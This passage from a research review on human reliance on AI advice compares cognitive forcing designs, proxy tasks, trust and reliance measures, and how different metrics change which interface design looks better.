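People who enjoy thinking disliked a design that made them think, perhaps because they felt they were already thinking hard enough and saw the extra step as a nuisance. If so, they were overconfident, because with simple explanations they had followed 77% of the AI's wrong suggestions about which ingredient to replace.

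### Guessing the AI's answer and making a decision

Ratings also depend on the task people do. Many studies of explanations use a proxy task in place of the decision that researchers care about. A common proxy is guessing the AI's answer, as people did in the second part of the bird study by Casolin and colleagues.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a proxy task with real decisions. Both experiments used the same 24 photographs of food and a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. For each photograph, the AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the food's nutrients.

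The AI's explanations either showed four plates it had identified as similar, leaving people to work out what the plates had in common, or listed the main ingredients it had recognised. Each participant who received explanations saw example plates in one half of the session and ingredient lists in the other.

In the proxy task, 183 crowd workers saw the plate's true fat content and the explanation, then guessed the AI's answer. In the other experiment, 102 crowd workers made their own judgments about the plates, 65 of whom received the AI's advice with explanations.

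| | Examples | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| **Guessing the AI's answer** | | |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Preferred this version | 62% | 38% |
| Right guesses | 64% | 64% |
| **Making the decision** | | |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred this version | 37% | 63% |
| Right decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Right decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

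People who made decisions trusted and preferred the version with ingredient lists, but they did significantly better with examples when the AI was wrong (p = 0.01). A designer who followed their preferences would have chosen the version with which they caught fewer errors. People who did the proxy task of guessing the AI's answer trusted and preferred the version with examples, which happened to be the better one, but their accuracy on that task showed no difference between the two. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

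They suggest that the proxy task worked like a forcing function. Someone who has to predict the AI's answer has a reason to study the explanation, whereas someone making a decision can accept the advice without reading it. Participants would have scored about 75% if they had ignored the explanations and assumed that the AI was always right. They scored only 64%, so many probably did try to use the explanations, though carelessness could also have lowered their scores.

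Preferences may have reversed because only the proxy task required people to study the explanations. In that task, 61% of people said the ingredient lists took more thought, so people may have preferred the easier kind. People making decisions could skip the lists and follow the advice. They may even have taken the more demanding explanation as a sign of a more competent AI. If this explanation is right, proxy tasks will tend to make explanations look more useful than they are in practice.

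Asking people to think aloud may have a similar effect. Buçinca and colleagues also had 11 people, mostly graduate students, make the same decisions while saying what they were thinking. Eight preferred the examples, as most people in the proxy task had. Talking through each decision may have made them examine the explanations more closely. But they also differed from the crowd workers in education and worked in a lab, and the study had no comparison group that worked silently.

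### Lower trust, same amount of editing

If people's reliance on an AI closely followed their stated trust in it, an interface that made them more suspicious should also make them rely on it less. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested such an interface for questions about research papers. The interface splits a language model's answer into separate claims and matches them with evidence from the papers. It marks claims the papers don't support and shows relevant claims the answer left out.

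Twenty-six NASA researchers and engineers each edited two drafts of about 300 words on Mars exploration, both written by a language model. They used PaperTrail for one and an interface with ordinary source citations for the other. The researchers measured reliance by how little of the draft each person changed:

reliance = 1 − (number of word edits / number of words in the longer version)

The count left out common words such as "the". A score of 1 means the person kept the draft's main wording, and lower scores mean more rewriting.

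| | Source citations | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the language model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |
| Workload | 4.10 | 4.12 |

Trust and usability both fell significantly with PaperTrail (p = 0.015 and p = 0.026), but reliance didn't change significantly. With ordinary citations, people who trusted the model more also edited less (correlation 0.57), but with PaperTrail the correlation was only 0.06.

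Participants mentioned time most often as an obstacle. The instructions suggested about 20 minutes per task, and the system was slow. One participant didn't believe everything the AI said but "figured it was close enough to complete the task at hand". The participants were also unpaid volunteers, so they had little to gain from a better draft. This fits the cost-benefit account, since doubting the AI raises the expected benefit of checking, but checking still takes time.

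However, the reliance score measures how much people edited, not how accurate the result was. Correcting a false figure might change one word, while polishing the style could change dozens. A person who checked every claim and found the draft sound would appear to rely on the AI completely. The study therefore shows that people didn't rewrite more when they trusted the model less, but not whether they corrected more errors.

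Stated trust can also depend on things other than quality. In *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026), 21 crowd workers compared pairs of answers to 30 questions. One answer in each pair drew on better evidence, but the workers trusted it more in only 84 of 300 comparisons. Their comments suggest that they often favoured the weaker answer because it was clearer or more practical.

The workers then saw the same pairs with short notes about each answer, such as a warning that one had no traceable source. They now trusted the better answer more in 165 comparisons. The size of the improvement may differ in other settings, because the notes were always true and practically identified the weaker answer, and because six people made 60% of the comparisons. Explanations can also mislead people. The 2020 paper by Buçinca and colleagues cites an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people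 trusted a biased model almost ten times more when misleading explanations hid its bias than when truthful ones revealed it.

### Effort, helpfulness and ownership

Even when ratings don't predict accuracy, they can show whether a design is tiring or unpleasant to use. In Ghosh and colleagues' study of questions about an AI's plan, people asked about its assumptions had the lowest overreliance, though not significantly lower than people asked no questions. Overall workload did not differ significantly among the four groups (p = 0.39), but people rated the assumption questions as less mentally demanding than both kinds of question together.

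The assumption questions reduced overreliance more than the what-if questions, but people rated the what-if questions more helpful. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that people misjudged which questions helped, but the difference in ratings between the two groups wasn't significant. The group that answered both kinds of question provides better evidence of a mismatch. They rated the questions significantly more helpful than either of the other groups did, but their overreliance wasn't significantly lower than anyone else's.

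People who were asked about assumptions were more likely than the control group to revise their first rating of whether the AI's work was ready to use (p = 0.03 after correction). This difference was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for differences between people and tasks, and a revised rating isn't necessarily a better one.

In separate interviews, 12 people tried both kinds of question and a version without any. Six preferred the assumption questions, four the what-if questions and one the version without questions. Only two would leave the questions out of everyday AI tools. This is evidence against a general dislike of forcing, although the participants were thinking aloud for a researcher and may have been more patient than people at work.

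A single design can also do badly on one rating and well on another. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) gave 24 people short writing tasks with a normal chatbot and six deliberately awkward ones. One chatbot required prompts of at least 20 words. Another made people draft their own reply before it answered, and a third showed its text only while they held down four keys.

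All six awkward chatbots increased people's workload and the time they took, but also their sense that the writing was their own. The same restriction could help or hinder people, depending on their goal. They tended to benefit from the extra effort when it went into the writing, and to find it an obstacle when it went into operating the interface.

### Would people use these designs?

Buçinca and colleagues worry that people will resist forcing designs and choose simpler ones. Martin-Boyle and colleagues warn that people may work around or abandon a system that is too burdensome. *Drag or Traction* (2026), a small study of designers, suggests that the people who most need the extra effort may be the least willing to accept it. One participant copied the AI's text word for word when nothing prevented it, then rejected every attempt to slow them down.

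One person is weak evidence, but the meal experiment supports the same conclusion. People high in Need for Cognition overrelied more with simple explanations, and they also liked cognitive forcing less.

Still, ratings from an experiment are a weak guide to adoption. Participants had to use the design they were given, and their rating of whether they would like to use it often is only a guess about what they would do. Adoption also depends on the alternatives. In the meal experiment, forcing scored 0.16 points lower than simple explanations but 0.49 points higher than no AI. Hospital staff might accept a forcing design if it were the only one offered, while people writing at home could easily switch to another chatbot.

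Letting people choose would be more informative. Vasconcelos and colleagues measured how much pay people would give up to see an explanation in a maze task, and the same method could measure how much they would give up to avoid a forcing step. A trial over several weeks could also show whether people get used to the step or learn to click through it.

### Forcing only where it is likely to help

Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the most effective forcing functions only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision substantially. People would then be interrupted less often and would be less likely to reject good advice because of an unnecessary interruption.

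The results of the meal experiment show why this could work. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of people who found the right ingredient by 19 percentage points. When it was right, forcing lowered that share by about 5 points. If the AI is right with probability p, the expected change in accuracy, in percentage points, is

change = 19 × (1 − p) − 5 × p

Forcing therefore raises accuracy when the AI is right less than about 79% of the time. It would add 7 points for an AI that is right half the time but subtract about 4 for one that is right 95% of the time. The threshold is uncertain because the 5-point loss is an estimate from rounded averages and people may behave differently with a better or worse AI.

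A system could use the AI's confidence to estimate p, the chance that the AI is right, for each question. In the review experiments by Bansal and colleagues, forcing people to think only about the half of the reviews where the AI was less confident would have covered seven of its eight errors. If the figures from the meal experiment applied there, forcing would raise accuracy by about 2 points on that half, where p was 0.72, and lower it by about 4 points on the other half, where p was 0.96.

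A system that interrupts users only when the AI's confidence is low depends on that confidence being a good guide to accuracy. If the AI is wrong but confident, the system won't interrupt, and people may take that as a sign that the advice is safe. Something like this may have happened in Swaroop and colleagues' logic-puzzle study, where mixing designs increased overreliance on immediate advice when there was no time pressure.

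A system could also adapt to the person. Because people low in Need for Cognition didn't mind the forcing designs, Buçinca and colleagues suggest giving them stricter ones. But people may accept a stricter design without being helped by it. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people making decisions about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations and did especially poorly among people low in Need for Cognition. A person's past overreliance may be a better guide to which design to use, as it was in the logic puzzles.

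Stakes and fatigue are two other possible criteria for when to use forcing. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026), a position paper, proposes requiring extra steps for high-stakes judgments and banning them for low-risk tasks and for emergencies that leave no time for a person to intervene. Extending that ban to all time pressure would go too far, because time pressure was the condition under which answering first reduced overreliance in the logic puzzles. *Drag or Traction* suggests easing the demands as a session goes on, after one participant stopped coping in the final condition. But the study didn't vary the order of the conditions, so the cause may have been that condition's difficulty rather than fatigue.

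A design can also lift its restrictions on the AI's help once the person has done some thinking. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) asked 398 people to write an essay on the four-day working week and then, without help, look for errors in AI-written passages. In their "Engage-to-Unlock" design, the chatbot began as a tutor and would write text for people only after their own draft contained a position and at least one argument for it.

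People using this design reported more effort than people using a standard chatbot. They spent longer writing but finished checking the passages sooner, and total time didn't differ significantly between the groups. They also sent the chatbot more prompts, so the extra effort didn't discourage them from using it.

A comparison group had the same tutor, but the chatbot's writing features unlocked after a delay copied from someone in the first group, whatever they had written themselves. They sent fewer prompts, took longer to check the passages, and were about as good at spotting the ones with errors. This suggests that tying access to people's own progress had more effect than a delay alone. However, Su and colleagues recruited this group later instead of assigning people to it at random, so differences between the participants could explain some of the result.

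## How the choice of measure decides which design looks better

In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, forcing designs and simple explanations tied on overall accuracy. The tie depended on how often the AI was wrong. The published averages cover all the meals together and the meals with wrong advice, and they imply a figure for the meals with right advice:

accuracy on right advice = (overall accuracy − 0.25 × accuracy on wrong advice) / 0.75

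Simple explanations: (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) / 0.75 = 0.72

Forcing: (0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) / 0.75 = 0.67

Users scored 19 percentage points higher with cognitive forcing than with simple explanations when the AI's advice was wrong, and about 5 points lower when it was right. With those differences, the two designs would tie overall if the AI were wrong about 21% of the time. Simple explanations would score higher below that error rate, and forcing would score higher above it. The AI in the experiment was wrong 25% of the time, and forcing was ahead by one point.

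The same calculation for people without AI gives 49% on the meals where the AI was wrong and about 40% on the rest. Forcing would therefore be the best of the three only if the AI's error rate were between about 21% and 55%. Above about 55%, people would do better without AI.

The tie also moves with the definition of a good answer. Buçinca and colleagues scored each meal in four ways:

| Measure | Gain from forcing, wrong advice | Loss from forcing, right advice | AI error rate at which the designs tie |
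|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient to replace | 19 points | 5 points | 21% |
| Right swap | 6 points | 5 points | 44% |
| Carbohydrate reduction | 8 points | 3 points | 29% |
| Similarity of flavour | 8 points | 3 points | 31% |

At the actual error rate of 25%, forcing averaged higher on finding the right ingredient, and simple explanations averaged higher on the other three measures. None of these overall differences was significant, but a researcher who reported only one measure could have made either design look slightly better.

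These ties are approximate. Rounding in the published averages alone means the first could be anywhere from about 16% to 25%, and sampling error widens that range much further. People would probably also behave differently with a better or worse AI, since Schoeffer and colleagues cite research in which people relied too much on highly accurate systems and too little on poor ones.

### Agreement, switching and relative reliance

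Many studies report how people responded to the advice as well as how accurate they were. Four measures are common, and He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, give formulas for all of them:

- **Agreement rate:** the share of all final answers that match the advice.
- **Switch rate:** the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the AI's answer.
- **Relative AI reliance:** the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the person changed to the right answer.
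- **Relative self-reliance:** the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the person kept the right answer.

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) introduced the two relative measures to distinguish people who made a mistake because of the AI's advice from people who would have made the same mistake without it.

The imaginary designs A and B from the income task use 20 profiles and an AI that is right on 15. Suppose a person gives the same first answers under both designs and disagrees with the AI on nine profiles. The AI is right on five of these, and the person is right on the other four.

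| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 16 of 20 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Agreement rate | 15 of 20 (75%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Switch rate | 4 of 9 (44%) | 8 of 9 (89%) |
| Relative AI reliance | 3 of 5 (60%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |

Design B is better on relative AI reliance, design A is better on relative self-reliance, and they tie on accuracy.

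The agreement and switch rates are calculated without the true answers, but the agreement rate limits how accurate someone can be. In a task with two options and an AI that is right 75% of the time, a person who agrees with it 95% of the time must score between 70% and 80%. Someone who agrees 75% of the time could score anything from 50% to 100%. The person using design B has therefore already reached the highest score possible at their rate of agreement, while the person using design A could still improve a lot without changing how often they agree.

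Schemmer and colleagues also give a condition for complementary performance. Let m be the number of cases in which the person starts out right and the advice is wrong, and n the number in which the person starts out wrong and the advice is right. The condition is

relative self-reliance × m > (1 − relative AI reliance) × n

Under design A, the left side of the condition is 0.75 × 4 = 3 and the right side is 0.40 × 5 = 2, so the person beats the AI by one profile. The condition compares the person's final score only with the AI's. To do better than they would have alone, the person must also gain more right answers by switching than they lose. Under design A, they gain three and lose one.

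### One experiment, several verdicts

Schemmer and colleagues tried the relative measures on 200 crowd workers, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged 16 reviews, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Half saw only the advice, and the rest also saw LIME highlights on the words that had influenced it. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose reviews for the study so that it was wrong on half of them.

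| | Advice only | Advice with highlights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% | p = 0.05 |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% | p = 0.54 |
| Final accuracy | 53.9% | 56.3% | Not significant |
| Change from first to final accuracy | −1.6 points | +2.5 points | p = 0.02 |

Highlights look better than plain advice on relative AI reliance and on the change in accuracy, but the two designs tie on the other two measures. The two accuracy measures give different results partly because the people who saw highlights happened to give slightly less accurate first answers (53.9% compared with 55.5%), which left them more room to improve. Neither group was significantly more accurate in the end than it had been alone.

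People who saw only the advice switched to it 29.6% of the time when it was right and 28.1% of the time when it was wrong (100% minus their relative self-reliance of 71.9%). Schemmer and colleagues take the high self-reliance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. Together, the two measures suggest instead that people hardly distinguished right advice from wrong, and that their self-reliance was high because they seldom changed their minds.

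With highlights, people switched to the AI's advice 38.9% of the time when it was right and 30.5% when it was wrong, a gap of about 8 points instead of 1.5. Schemmer and colleagues argue that people must have become better at telling right advice from wrong, because a general rise in reliance would have significantly lowered relative self-reliance. But each percentage has a margin of about 3 points either way, so chance could explain the wider gap.

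In the bird study by Casolin and colleagues, examples made people more likely to switch to the advice they were given, whether it was right or wrong. Examples therefore looked better on one of the two measures and worse on the other. A paper that reported only one could have recommended examples or warned against them, depending on the measure.

A single score that combines both kinds of success has the same problem as accuracy. Mishra and colleagues found that written explanations raised a combined score for "appropriate reliance" by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

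### How much people rely, and when

Counting right and wrong switches gives every mistake the same weight, whether the person rejected the AI when it had a 51% chance of being right or a 99% chance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* instead measures reliance by the score people lose when they follow the AI too often, too rarely or in the wrong cases.

In this framework, a person's reliance level is the probability that they choose the AI's answer when it differs from their own. They overrely on the AI if their level is higher than that of an ideal reasoner, who always picks the answer more likely to be right. Overreliance in this sense is a general tendency rather than a single acceptance of wrong advice.

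To put the two losses on a common scale, the framework adds two reference points. The rational baseline is the score from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better, and the rational benchmark is the ideal reasoner's score. The distance between them, Δ, is the most that collaboration could add:

Δ = benchmark − baseline

reliance loss = (benchmark − best possible score at the person's reliance level) / Δ

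discrimination loss = (best possible score at the person's reliance level − actual score) / Δ

In the income example, the AI gets 15 profiles right and the person alone gets 14, so the baseline is 15. If we assume for simplicity that the ideal reasoner can always tell which of two conflicting answers is right, it fails only on the one profile where both are wrong. The benchmark is then 19, and Δ is 4.

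Under design A, the person takes the AI's answer in four of the nine disagreements. Choosing the best four would give a score of 18, but the person scores 16. The reliance loss is (19 − 18) / 4 = 25% and the discrimination loss is (18 − 16) / 4 = 50%. Under design B, the person takes the AI's answer in eight of the nine. They score 16, the best possible score for someone who takes it eight times, so the reliance loss is 75% and the discrimination loss is zero.

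The discrimination loss of zero is a little misleading, because this person followed wrong advice on three of the four profiles they had initially judged correctly. People who accept nearly everything have few chances to choose badly between cases, and someone who accepts everything has no discrimination loss. A low discrimination loss is good evidence of discrimination only when the reliance loss is also low.

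### Three experiments re-analysed

The same paper applies the framework to three earlier experiments, starting with Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews. Lai and Tan had concluded that people performed better as the interface gave them more information from the AI. The re-analysis found that people would have scored higher in almost every condition by following the AI every time. Even the ideal reasoner could do only slightly better than the AI alone, because people's own answers added so little.

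The re-analysis did reveal a difference between two designs. Reliance losses were similar whether people were told the AI's accuracy or shown highlighted words, but the discrimination loss was smaller with the accuracy figure. The figure was the same for every review, so it couldn't identify the wrong answers, but it may have helped people decide when they were unsure enough of their own judgment to defer.

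The second re-analysis covers the law-school questions from the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, who had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did rely on it more than the ideal reasoner would have, but this lowered their scores very little. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. This evidence suggests that making people warier of the AI in general would hardly have raised their scores, and that they needed more help telling which of its answers to doubt.

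For the third, the paper uses the earlier crowdsourced experiment led by Riccardo Fogliato, in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Performance had been about the same whether people saw the AI's estimate immediately or only after giving their own answer. In the re-analysis, answering first lowered the reliance loss, meaning that people came closer to relying on the AI the right amount. It also slightly raised the discrimination loss, so people were no better at choosing when to rely on the AI.

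The measured benefit also depended on the form of the answer. Participants gave both a probability and a yes-or-no prediction for each defendant. With the AI's help, their probabilities were clearly better than those of unaided people, but their yes-or-no predictions were only about as good. An experiment that recorded only yes-or-no predictions would have missed most of the benefit.

The benchmarks in these re-analyses are upper estimates because they assume the ideal reasoner knows how each case in the data turned out. A more cautious method supported the same conclusions, but some of what the paper counts as discrimination loss may have been unavoidable for any real person.

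### What researchers usually measure

Accuracy is still the most common measure, even among researchers who set out to study appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis counted the measures in their 22 studies:

| Measure | Studies that used it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Overreliance | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 |
| Underreliance | 8 |
| Agreement rate | 8 |
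| Switch rate | 8 |
| Accuracy when the first answer and the advice differed | 5 |

At least five studies measured overreliance but not underreliance. A design that makes people suspicious of all advice would look successful in such a study, and researchers would see the harm only if they also measured how often people rejected correct advice. Measurement in the wider field is probably less complete than this table suggests, because Raees and Papangelis excluded studies that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching.

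The review shows how much the verdict on a design can depend on the measure. It lists cognitive forcing among the methods that improved reliance, citing the meal experiment as evidence, although overall accuracy in that experiment did not change.

Researchers also use different names for the same behaviour, so a reader comparing abstracts could easily mistake a good result for a bad one. Suppose someone's first answer is wrong, the advice is right, and they switch to it. In the oldest scheme this is "appropriate reliance", and Schemmer and colleagues call it "correct AI reliance". It is "beneficial over-reliance" in a scheme by Federico Cabitza and colleagues for judging whether the technology dominated the person, which two of the 22 studies use.

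### Measuring can change the behaviour

The relative measures require a first answer, so researchers who use them to evaluate a simple explanation design have to add a forcing step to it. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that this step may reduce overreliance, and they think anchoring could explain why their participants so rarely switched to correct advice.

They suggest instead using the answers of people who worked without AI to predict what others would have answered on their own. The meal experiment allows a rough version of this. On the meals where the AI was wrong, people found the right ingredient 49% of the time alone, 8% with simple explanations and 27% with forcing. If advice never turned a wrong answer right on those meals, about 16% of the people who would have been right stayed right with simple explanations (8/49), and about 55% did with forcing (27/49). On the meals where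 the AI was right, a similar calculation suggests that advice with simple explanations corrected about 54% of the errors people would have made alone, and advice with forcing corrected about 45%.

On these measures, cognitive forcing more than tripled relative self-reliance and lowered relative AI reliance by about 9 points. Overall accuracy in the same data differed by one point. The estimates for simple explanations didn't require participants to answer first, but they apply only to groups, not to what any particular person would have done.

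### When people could say "I don't know"

Most experiments on AI advice require an answer to every question. In real decisions, people can often withhold judgment, for example by ordering another test or asking a colleague. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice changes how often people withhold judgment.

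In their five experiments, 3,132 participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could leave an answer blank or write "I don't know". The researchers chose questions that the language model in the study, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong, so following its advice was rarely a sensible way to save effort.

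In the first experiment, people without AI withheld 36% of their answers, compared with 6% for people who could ask the AI. When the experiment was repeated with stored AI responses, the figures were 44% and 3%.

Later experiments added money. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for withholding. The table shows the results of the fourth experiment, in which people could choose whether to ask for advice. The shares of wrong answers follow from the other two columns:

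| | Right | Withheld | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No money at stake, no AI | 28% | 32% | 40% |
| No money at stake, AI available | 11% | 2% | 87% |
| Money at stake, no AI | 27% | 41% | 32% |
| Money at stake, AI available | 16% | 8% | 76% |

An ordinary accuracy score gives one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. When no money was at stake, access to the AI lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points. But it raised the share of wrong answers by 47 percentage points, because people also answered questions they would otherwise have left unanswered.

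With money at stake, people without AI would lose an average of about 3 cents over the six questions, and people with AI about 36 cents. The two groups' accuracy differed by only 11 points. Someone who withheld every answer would have had an accuracy of zero but a better payoff than either group.

People with AI were also more confident. In the third experiment, with no money at stake, they rated their confidence at 75.9 out of 100 on average, compared with 29.6 for people without AI.

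Asking people to rate their confidence may have changed how they behaved. Participants without AI or money at stake withheld 17% of their answers when they had to rate their confidence after each question, and 32% in the next experiment, which dropped the ratings. Marcoccia and colleagues had suspected that the ratings encouraged guessing. The difference fits that suspicion but isn't conclusive, because it compares separate groups of participants.

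The last two experiments were nearly identical, except that people had to request the advice in one and saw it automatically in the other. Making people ask is one of the cognitive forcing designs from the meal experiment, but here it did almost nothing to preserve their willingness to withhold answers. With no money at stake, people withheld 2% of their answers when they had to ask for advice and 1% when it appeared automatically. With money at stake, the figures were 8% and 7%. People asked so often (for 5.3 of the six questions when no money was at stake) that the extra step was hardly an obstacle.

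Money helped a little more. It made people ask for advice less often and get more answers right. In the last two experiments, it also raised the share of answers that people with AI withheld by about 6 percentage points, but they still withheld far fewer than people without AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately gave participants wrong advice, so the results don't show how often AI makes people worse off. They also tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on the questions. All three failed the hardest one but often got the others right. Nobody has yet tested whether advice that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers as much. With such advice, answering more often could be an improvement, and a researcher would need to know how harmful a wrong answer would be before deciding which design was better.

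### The same designs on different measures

The table below compares pairs of designs from the main experiments. A design's name is in plain type if the researchers reported it as better, and in italics if it is ahead only when averages are compared. "Tie" means the researchers found no clear difference.

| Designs compared | Task | Overall score | When the AI was wrong | When the AI was right | Learning or recall |
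|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the top answer, or confidence figure only | Beer reviews | Tie | Confidence figure only | Explanation | No data |
| Highlights, or advice only | Fake hotel reviews, answering first | Tie | Tie | Highlights | No data |
| Heatmap, or score only | Circuit boards | Heatmap | *Heatmap* | *Heatmap* | No data |
| Forcing, or simple explanation | Meals, right ingredient | Tie | Forcing | *Simple explanation* | No data |
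| Answer first, or advice at once | Logic puzzles with a clock | Tie | Answer first | No data | No data |
| Explanation only, or advice with explanation | House prices | Tie | *Explanation only* | *Advice with explanation* | No data |
| Explanation only, or advice with explanation | Exercise choices, people low in Need for Cognition | No data | Advice with explanation | No data | Explanation only |
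| Contrast with the likely mistake, or ordinary explanation | Exercise choices | Tie | Tie | No data | Contrast |
| Chatbot throughout, or no AI | Essay in 30 minutes | Tie | No data | No data | No AI |
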